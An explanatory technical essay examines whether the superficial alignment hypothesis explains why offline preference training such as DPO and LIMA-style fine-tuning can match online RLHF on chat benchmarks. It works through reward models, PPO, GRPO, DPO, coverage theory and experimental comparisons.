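# The superficial alignment hypothesis as an explanation of why offline training can match online RLHF on chat benchmarks

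## Fine-tuning, and the difference between offline and online training

The superficial alignment hypothesis, as stated in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is that a language model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", whereas alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of raw text. Alignment is the later training that turns the model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, the pretrained model can already write in thousands of styles, including that of a helpful expert, and alignment teaches it to use that one.

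If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, alignment should require little training data. Zhou and colleagues drew this conclusion and tested it by training a model on only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is also relevant to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used for ChatGPT. RLHF is usually online, meaning that the model keeps writing new answers during training and learns from their scores. Offline methods learn from a dataset collected beforehand, which is simpler and takes less computing, and in some comparisons they have done about as well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported that their offline method matched or beat RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

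### From a base model to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. To generate text, the model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. The training methods below all change $\pi(y \mid x)$.

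Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that stops just before the name of the US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, John McCain and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with assistant training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops. Both models have the fact but differ in the form of their answers, and the hypothesis generalizes from cases like this one.

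The simplest way to stop the rambling is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and continue next-token training on them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote demonstrations, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 prompts. SFT trains the model to imitate one particular answer by raising its probability token by token, but provides no information about which other answers would have been worse or just as good.

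### Reward models and reinforcement learning

People often find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and RLHF exploits this. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from the rankings to give any answer a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

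$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 about 88%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected. Only the difference counts, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt would change nothing. (DPO, below, depends on this.)

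Next, in the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares the reward with the expected reward, as estimated by a third network called the value model. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether a token's probability goes up or down. PPO also clips the update. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio since the model wrote the answer, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

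The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds substantial memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, 64 in that paper. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A program can check the answers to problems like these, so no reward model is needed. Training with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable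 rewards (RLVR).

### The objective, its solution, and DPO

A reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it learned from, and a model free to chase its score will drift away from them. Hence a penalty for drifting. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

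Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the SFT model that training starts from. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from the new model. The constant $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

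The formula multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(reward/$\beta$), then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of all those products, so that the new probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose a model gives a curt answer with probability 0.9 and a friendly answer with the same content with probability 0.1, and the friendly answer has a reward 1 unit higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the friendly answer's weight relative to the curt one grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the friendly answer becomes almost certain.

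So the ideal result of RLHF is a reweighting of answers the reference model could already give, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. This gives the hypothesis only limited support, because reweighting can also favor correct solutions that the reference model rarely finds. A model that went from finding a solution once in a thousand attempts to finding it nearly always would have gained an ability by any practical standard.

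Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only their difference, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss yields the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

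$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Multiplied by $\beta$, each acts as a reward. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between these rewards into a predicted probability that a labeler would choose $y_w$, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. When training starts, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update then pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, most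 strongly on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. But because the loss depends only on the gap, both probabilities often fall, as Lambert notes, with the rejected answer's falling further.

DPO needs no separate reward model and never samples from the model during training. In theory, it has the same optimum as RLHF if human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. But Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out that a fall in the DPO loss doesn't guarantee any particular increase in expected reward, and with a finite dataset much depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the answers that the best reachable model would give.

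### Offline, semi-online and online

Lanchantin and colleagues distinguish online, semi-online and offline training by $s$, the number of parameter updates that pass before the model that generates the training answers receives the latest parameters. At $s = 1$, every update uses answers from the current model, so training is online. At $s = \infty$, all the answers date from before training, so training is offline. Values in between are semi-online, and they tried 5, 10 and 100. They ran DPO across the whole range, which shows that the choice of loss is separate from the choice of schedule and that DPO isn't necessarily offline, though people often treat the terms as synonyms.

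| Procedure | Updates between refreshes | Source of the training answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | never refreshed | people |
| DPO on fixed pairs | never refreshed | the starting model, or other models |
| Best-of-n filtering, one round | never refreshed | the starting model |
| Iterative DPO | one pass through the dataset | the model from the previous round |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 to 100 | the model a few updates earlier |
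| PPO | one or several | the current model, or nearly |
| Online DPO, GRPO | 1 | the current model |

Best-of-n filtering, which Lambert treats under the name of rejection sampling, goes as follows. The model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the developers run SFT on the winners. One round of this is offline. Repeating it with the improved model moves it into the semi-online range, next to iterative DPO, where developers train on the whole dataset, let the resulting model write a new set of answers, and train again. (Best-of-n at the moment of use, where the system shows the user the top-scoring answer, changes no parameters and has no place on the scale.)

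Even in online RLHF, the human judgments are mostly about answers from earlier models. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from SFT models, and only some came from models already in PPO training. During PPO, the model generates new answers, and a reward model trained on earlier answers scores them.

"Offline" also differs from "off-policy", though the two usually coincide. Data are on-policy if the model being trained, or one very close to it, generated them, and off-policy otherwise. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, follow the common practice of pairing "offline off-policy" with "online on-policy". But the standard recipe in the DPO paper samples both answers in each pair from the reference model. That dataset is fixed, yet it is on-policy at the first update and becomes less so only as training changes the model. By contrast, Lambert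 reports that the preference data for two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the preferred answers from an outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Both kinds of dataset count as offline. Comparing training on the second kind with online training changes both when the data are collected and which model writes them, so either could explain a gap in scores.

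### How the benchmarks score a model

Three of the benchmarks that matter here measure chat, with another language model as judge.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with a baseline answer also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then sets the length term to zero.

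*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 marks each reply out of 10, and a model's score is the average of the 160 marks.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 prompts from users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena down to 500 difficult ones. A judge model rates each answer against a GPT-4 answer on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the ratings are converted into a win rate.

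The other two are mathematics tests with right and wrong answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them for testing. The score is the share of problems answered with the correct final number. MATH500 is a selection of 500 competition problems that typically need longer derivations, according to *SPOT* (2026). A program checks the final answers in both tests.

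GSM8K and MATH500 are no use for judging what AI can currently do. *SEAL* (2026) lists GSM8K among the benchmarks that leading models have saturated, and evaluators now test those models on much harder material, such as the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). The two older tests are used here to measure small open models, which can still improve on them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, solved 47.4% of MATH500 before Lanchantin and colleagues trained it further.

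Chat benchmarks and mathematics tests both measure a mix of style and ability. Arena-Hard prompts are mostly technical problems, and a wrong answer can lose even if it is well written. Exact-match scores also depend partly on style. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026), for instance, the grading program takes the last number in the output as the answer. A base model that solves the problem but keeps writing and ends on a different number gets no credit, so a little training in when to stop would look like a gain in arithmetic.

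### What the hypothesis would have to explain

The superficial alignment hypothesis offers one explanation of why offline training can match online RLHF on chat benchmarks. If alignment only selects a style of answering, a fixed set of examples can show that style, and fresh samples add little. Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. But he calls the hypothesis wrong, because reinforcement learning on math problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and then do better across a range of reasoning tests.

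Both observations could be true if style explains the chat results and something else explains the mathematics results. But a tie on a chat benchmark has other possible causes. The judge may be too coarse to detect a real difference, or the offline dataset may consist of the starting model's own answers, making it so similar to online data that the schedule matters little. In either case, the scores would match even if alignment taught much more than style.

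## Why learning a style might not need fresh samples

The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't by itself imply that offline training will match online training on chat. The full argument has these steps:

1. Training a model for chat changes mainly the style of its answers.
2. The starting model already produces the desired style fairly often.
3. A fixed dataset of answers therefore contains many pairs that differ in that style.
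4. Chat judges reward the style.
5. So the model can learn what judges reward from the fixed dataset, and fresh samples add little.

The claim that chat training mainly changes style is the superficial alignment hypothesis applied to chat, and people dispute it. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", because mathematics, coding and other skills keep improving as the number of training examples grows. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial changes alone were enough to make a base model safe and non-toxic, but left it behind the fully aligned model on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. The argument about chat can still hold despite both findings if chat benchmarks mostly measure the superficial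 part of alignment.

The hypothesis only partly supports the claim that the starting model produces the style fairly often. Zhou and colleagues place the style in the pretrained model's distribution, but their wording doesn't imply any particular frequency. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) more generally criticises the lack of precise definitions for "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" in the hypothesis. A tone that appears in one answer out of five and a proof that appears in one out of a million are both "in" the model, but training on them is very different.

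If the starting model wrote the dataset's answers, a style it uses often will also often distinguish winning answers from losing ones. But these contrasts can also come from other models' answers. The 2024 Interconnects newsletter article *How RLHF works, part 2* describes how this happened in popular preference datasets. GPT-4 picked the winners, and it tends to pick long answers and answers that resemble its own. Most winning answers therefore came from OpenAI models or looked as if they did, while the losing ones often came from weaker open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Training on these pairs makes GPT-4-like text more probable, whatever the starting model's habits were.

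The claim that judges reward style is separate from the hypothesis. A judge that checked only facts would not reward a friendly tone, and the argument would fail. The conclusion also requires that judges reward little else that online training could improve.

### Counting the contrasts

Suppose a developer samples four answers to each prompt from the starting model and builds preference pairs from them. A pair can teach a trait directly only if one answer has it and the other lacks it. If each answer has the trait with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that the four answers include both kinds is

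$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

The table lists this chance for several values of $p$, along with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model at which the trait becomes certain. Dropping every answer without the trait and multiplying the probability of each remaining answer by $1/p$ achieves this minimum, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/p)$.

| Share of answers with the trait | Prompts with a usable contrast | Usable prompts out of 10,000 | Cost of making the trait certain |
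|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 40 | 6.9 nats |
| 1% | 3.9% | 394 | 4.6 nats |
| 5% | 18.5% | 1,855 | 3.0 nats |
| 20% | 59% | 5,888 | 1.6 nats |
| 50% | 87.5% | 8,750 | 0.7 nats |

Take a style trait present in 20% of answers. The fixed dataset has a contrast on 59% of prompts, and fresh samples could raise that to 87.5% at most, which is about half as many again. Now take a correct solution present in 0.1% of answers. The fixed dataset has 40 useful prompts out of 10,000, and an offline run is stuck with those 40 however many times it goes over them. An online run starts with the same 40. But if training on them lifts the success rate to 1%, the next 10,000 prompts yield 394 contrasts, and at 5% they yield 1,855. By the time the rate reaches 50%, contrasts are about 220 times as common as at the start. (After that they become scarcer again, because more and more groups of four are all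 correct.)

This picture simplifies by assuming the same rate on every prompt, which is plausible for tone of voice but wrong for mathematics. A model that solves about half of MATH500, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did, presumably finds correct solutions often on many problems and very rarely on others. The picture also assumes that the starting model wrote the data. If a person or a stronger model writes the solutions, a fixed dataset can include a correct one for every prompt.

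Some cases fall in between. In its Llama 3 announcement, quoted by Interconnects, Meta said that the model sometimes produced the right reasoning for reasoning questions it struggled to answer, and that preference training with PPO and DPO taught it to select that reasoning. This is a gain in ability, but it looks a lot like the style case in the table.

### Coverage

The difference between 20% and 0.1% is a difference in coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how much coverage each kind of training needs. They look at how much more probable an answer can become when some other model $\pi$ replaces the reference model. Global coverage means that a single constant bounds this ratio for every model $\pi$ under consideration:

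$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

A reference model that gave every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ would satisfy global coverage. Local coverage is weaker and requires a bound only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, whereas local coverage is enough for online RLHF. If the learned reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers, DPO falls short of the best possible model by at most about $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The bound for RLHF replaces $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ with the local constant, which is never larger.

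Their proof that DPO can fail without global coverage uses a world with three possible answers, of which the reference model writes only two. Suppose that DPO's implicit reward is too low by just 0.01 on each of those two. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The missing 9.5% has to go somewhere, and it goes to the third answer, which no labeler has ever compared with anything. Since the reference model never writes that answer, the KL divergence is infinite. Online RLHF samples from the model in training, so the third answer would turn up and the KL penalty would push it back down. (This assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, since an infinite reward could outweigh any penalty.)

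In the worked example, making the model always produce the trait multiplies the probability of each answer that has it by 5 for the style and by 1,000 for the correct solution. The style target is 1.6 nats from the original model, and the solution target is 6.9 nats from it. Any coverage condition that includes the target must therefore have a constant of at least 5 for the style and at least 1,000 for the solution.

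Taken literally, however, the theory counts against offline training even on chat, because no reference model gives a reasonable probability to every possible string of text, so global coverage fails for style too. But Song and colleagues show later in the same paper that DPO can raise the probability of the best answer even when the dataset doesn't contain it, provided that rewards are weighted sums of an answer's features and the data cover those features well. DPO can do this while lowering the probability of every answer in the dataset. A polite opening or a numbered list plausibly behaves like such a feature, because a model that has learned to prefer it can use it in answers that nobody collected. The correct solution to a new problem is much harder to put together from the features of old solutions. Applying the result to style is an extrapolation, though, since the proof covers only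 a linear model with no prompts.

Song and colleagues also tried a hybrid method, HyPO, which trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and uses fresh, unlabeled samples only to estimate the KL penalty. On a summarization task with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats. On chat, where they trained only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. The MT-Bench score was 7.75 with DPO and 8.09 with HyPO, but the model had scored 8.10 before either kind of training. So fresh samples seem to help somewhat on chat even when nobody labels or scores them, and the style argument gives no reason to expect that. HyPO still did worse than PPO on summaries, and Song and colleagues accept that coverage may not explain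 everything online RLHF does.

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, but in the worked example it improves during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze that improvement in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In the worst case, a learner that sees only samples from the initial model needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target. Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance, and $C$ measures how poorly those samples cover the target. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, ignoring constants and a factor for the size of the search region.

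As a rough example, let $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with $C = 5$ for the style and $C = 1{,}000$ for the rare solution. Offline training then needs 500 comparisons for the style and 100,000 for the rare solution, while online training needs 100 and about 2,300. The online advantage grows from a factor of 5 to a factor of 43. Both kinds of training need about $C$ samples at the start, because training can't reinforce correct solutions until the first few have been found.

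### When judging is easier than producing

Kim and colleagues assume that every fresh batch gets labels from the true preferences. A program that checks mathematical answers comes close to this, but ordinary RLHF doesn't. It scores fresh answers with a reward model trained on old comparisons. Those scores add no new information about what people like, so any benefit from fresh answers must have another source.

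Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, start from this puzzle. They prove that RLHF and DPO should end up with the same model if optimization is exact and the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions. They then compare the two in practice, on summarizing forum posts with Pythia models. Both arms use the DPO loss. The offline arm trains on human preference pairs. For the online arm, they train a reward model on the same pairs, sample 25 summaries per prompt, and make a new pair out of the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. GPT-4o then compares each model's summaries with human-written ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

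| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO, sampling from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, sampling from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

To save computing, Swamy and colleagues sampled their "online" data from the starting model in one batch and didn't refresh it during training. The run that sampled from the SFT model is therefore offline on the scale that Lanchantin and colleagues use, so fresh samples can't explain its lead of about six points. The lead may come from training on the model's own summaries, whereas the human pairs came from a variety of models, or from taking the best and worst of 25 summaries.

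Another of their experiments supports the first possibility. When the offline pairs also came from the SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, offline DPO scored 56.8% and the online run from the SFT model 58.8%, so most of the gap was gone. Sampling again from the offline DPO model gave 65.2%. That is some evidence for refreshing, although this run also had an extra round of training. (In the original experiment at 1.4B, a second pass over the offline data raised the win rate only to 52.2%.)

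Swamy and colleagues argue that coverage can't be the whole explanation, since a gap remained even though both arms used the same kind of regularization. More data didn't help much either: nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the 1.4B model's score from 56.1% to 56.6%.

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where you can judge a path by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. A neural network can learn a simple judge from fewer comparisons. Online training then searches only among models that are optimal according to some simple judge, whereas DPO searches among all models. As evidence, they found that a 1.4B reward model was about as good as a 6.9B one at picking the best of up to 25 summaries written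 by a 6.9B model.

If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. They tested this in two ways, each time running online DPO on top of the offline DPO model. In the original 1.4B experiment, that extra step had added almost ten points. The first test limited summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan, so producing a summary should be about as easy as judging one. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO 23.2%. The second test used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a human reference in the same order. The models couldn't see the reference, so an accurate judge would more or less have to know its text, and could then write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO 0.352.

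These are good tests, but their results are easy to explain in other ways. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, a reward model that can't predict the score gives an online learner little useful signal under any theory. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the ROUGE-L result to a language model too limited to represent the best policy, and proves that online DPO may be unable to improve on offline DPO in that situation.

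### Where the two accounts disagree

Coverage theory looks at how rare good answers are. The account based on judging and producing looks at how hard they are to write. For chat style and for very hard problems the two agree, but they come apart in the other cases:

| | Producing is about as easy as judging | Producing is much harder than judging |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers are common | A friendly tone: both predict a small online advantage | A problem the model solves one time in five: coverage predicts a small advantage, Swamy and colleagues a large one |
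| Good answers are rare | An unusual sign-off the model almost never writes: coverage predicts a large advantage, Swamy and colleagues a small one | A proof the model almost never finds: both predict a large advantage |

A tie on chat therefore can't distinguish between them. The experiments on summaries can't either, because they changed the task or the reward without keeping the frequency of good answers constant.

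Shi and colleagues give the judging account some mathematical support. In a two-token task where the reward depends on only $k$ out of $d$ features, this simplicity keeps a reward model's error to at most about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO has to learn a more complicated quantity, which mixes the reward with the reference model's predictions of later tokens, and its error is at least about $d/n$. These bounds favor the reward model only when $n$ is below roughly $d^2/(k \log d)$, and with more data they don't separate the methods. Shi and colleagues also prove that DPO can beat RLHF when the reward model is too weak to represent the true reward.

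*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) raises a more direct objection. A DPO-trained model can also score answers, with the change in an answer's log-probability acting as its reward. If DPO is at a disadvantage because the model must also learn to write good answers, its scores should be less accurate where writing them is hard. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The DPO-style reward model was right on 99.3% of new examples, slightly better than an ordinary reward model at 98.0%, but generated no correct cycles. So a model can learn to score answers this way without learning to write them.

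They attribute DPO's weakness as a judge to its reliance on surface wording. After training on statements of agreement and disagreement, DPO-style judges were perfect on the original wordings but only about 2% accurate on paraphrases, while ordinary reward models got both right. This suggests another reason for parity on chat, though it doesn't explain the whole gap between offline and online training. If doing well on chat is mostly a matter of learning wording, a method that learns mostly from wording should do relatively well there.

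### Four predictions

If style explains offline parity on chat, the following should hold.

1. A small number of examples should be enough for chat. A model trained on a thousand or so good answers should come close to one trained on many more. If chat scores kept climbing steadily with the size of the dataset, that would count against the explanation.

2. Offline and online training should tie on chat, provided that the fixed dataset shows the style the judge likes. This isn't a safe bet, as Swamy and colleagues cite several comparisons that online methods won, including one by Tang and colleagues (2024). A tie would also be fairly weak evidence, since a coarse judge could produce one too.

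3. The gap should widen on capability-changing tasks, especially where the starting model rarely succeeds. Lanchantin and colleagues tested both chat and mathematics, so their results bear on this directly. Coverage theory and the judging account predict the same widening, and neither of them needs the superficial alignment hypothesis to do so.

4. Any online advantage on chat should shrink when evaluators control for style, for instance with length-controlled win rates. This is the prediction that best separates style from its rivals. If online training made the content of answers better, its lead should survive the correction.

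## Evidence from small training sets and from prompting alone

If chat training mainly selects a style, about a thousand good examples should teach most of it, and a good prompt might bring it out with no training at all. Researchers tried both in 2023 and got high scores. Neither experiment included an online training run, so the scores alone don't show that offline training can match online RLHF.

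### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, and ran plain SFT on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were deliberately varied, while the answers all had the manner of a helpful assistant. They used no reward model and no reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA. (They did pick the final checkpoint by hand, using 50 held-out prompts, which amounts to a very small dose of human feedback on fresh answers.)

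LIMA and five other models then answered 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answer with another model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with the same instructions, and its judgments showed largely the same trends. The crowd workers rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

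These percentages count ties in LIMA's favor. A critical forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* (2023), lists the wins and losses separately, which gives this breakdown:

| LIMA against | LIMA better | Neither | Other model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

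The post's author estimates that without ties LIMA would win 54% of comparisons against DaVinci003 and 29% against GPT-4. Even the result against DaVinci003 is weak evidence that LIMA is better. With one judgment per prompt, LIMA had about 132 wins and 105 losses, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

The bigger problem is that the comparisons don't isolate the effect of online RLHF. Only Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues trained themselves on 52,000 examples, shares LIMA's base model. LIMA beat it two to one with a fraction of the data, which is a good result for small datasets, but Alpaca is also an SFT model, so both sides of the comparison are offline. The other four opponents differ from LIMA in base model, data and often size, as well as in alignment method. If LLaMA 65B was a better base model than DaVinci003's, LIMA could have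 won despite worse alignment. For the same reason, the loss to GPT-4 doesn't show that RLHF would have helped LIMA. A controlled test would have trained LLaMA 65B once on LIMA's fixed examples and once with online RLHF.

The forum post also complains that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks and tested safety only on LIMA, which responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. One commenter replied that benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge, measure capabilities that alignment training doesn't improve. Another thought human comparisons were generally better than benchmarks and pointed out that GPT-4 was the strongest opponent available. Both replies are fair, but neither makes up for the lack of safety results from the other models.

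An objection that is harder to answer is that Zhou and colleagues infer from the hypothesis that a small set of examples can "sufficiently tune" a model, but never say how good is sufficient. When they graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand, half were excellent and 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. They also concede that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often leads to a weak answer, and that LIMA is less robust than commercial models. The reweighting in RLHF should be able to make good answers more dependable, so a model could have learned the right style from 1,000 examples and still gain a lot from further training.

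### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller LLaMA 7B on various datasets and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples each, training on Stack Exchange data produced significantly better scores than training on wikiHow data, where every prompt is a how-to question. They attributed this to the diversity of the Stack Exchange prompts, but acknowledged that the two sites differ in other ways. Using unfiltered Stack Exchange data lowered the score by half a point. Making the filtered dataset up to 16 times larger did not improve the score.

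The style explanation predicts the plateau. The half-point difference is harder to interpret, because the filter selected for both content and style. It kept answers that other users had voted up, which is mostly about content, and dropped answers that were very short, very long or written in the first person, which is about style.

Zhou and colleagues also tested LIMA in live, multi-turn chats. The model had been trained on 1,000 single exchanges, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After they added 30 dialogues to the training data, the new model failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how conversations work, so this is probably their best evidence that tuning brings out abilities a model already has. But they ran only ten conversations per model and graded the replies themselves.

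### Other small datasets

Careful curation mattered less than LIMA suggested. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest of Alpaca's 52,000 answers. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained on LIMA's data in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA model in 28.3%. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so the judge's bias toward long answers can't be the main reason. In a separate test, human raters preferred the new model to one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the 1,000 answers with more detail and better structure but the same content. Averaged over three base models, models trained on the rewritten answers won 59.9% of comparisons with models trained on LIMA's data and lost 20.2%.

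These results support the hypothesis, since a crude filter and a change of presentation were enough to beat a hand-curated dataset. But Zhao and colleagues also say that models trained on the 1,000 longest answers perform worse than models trained on preference data, for instance with RLHF.

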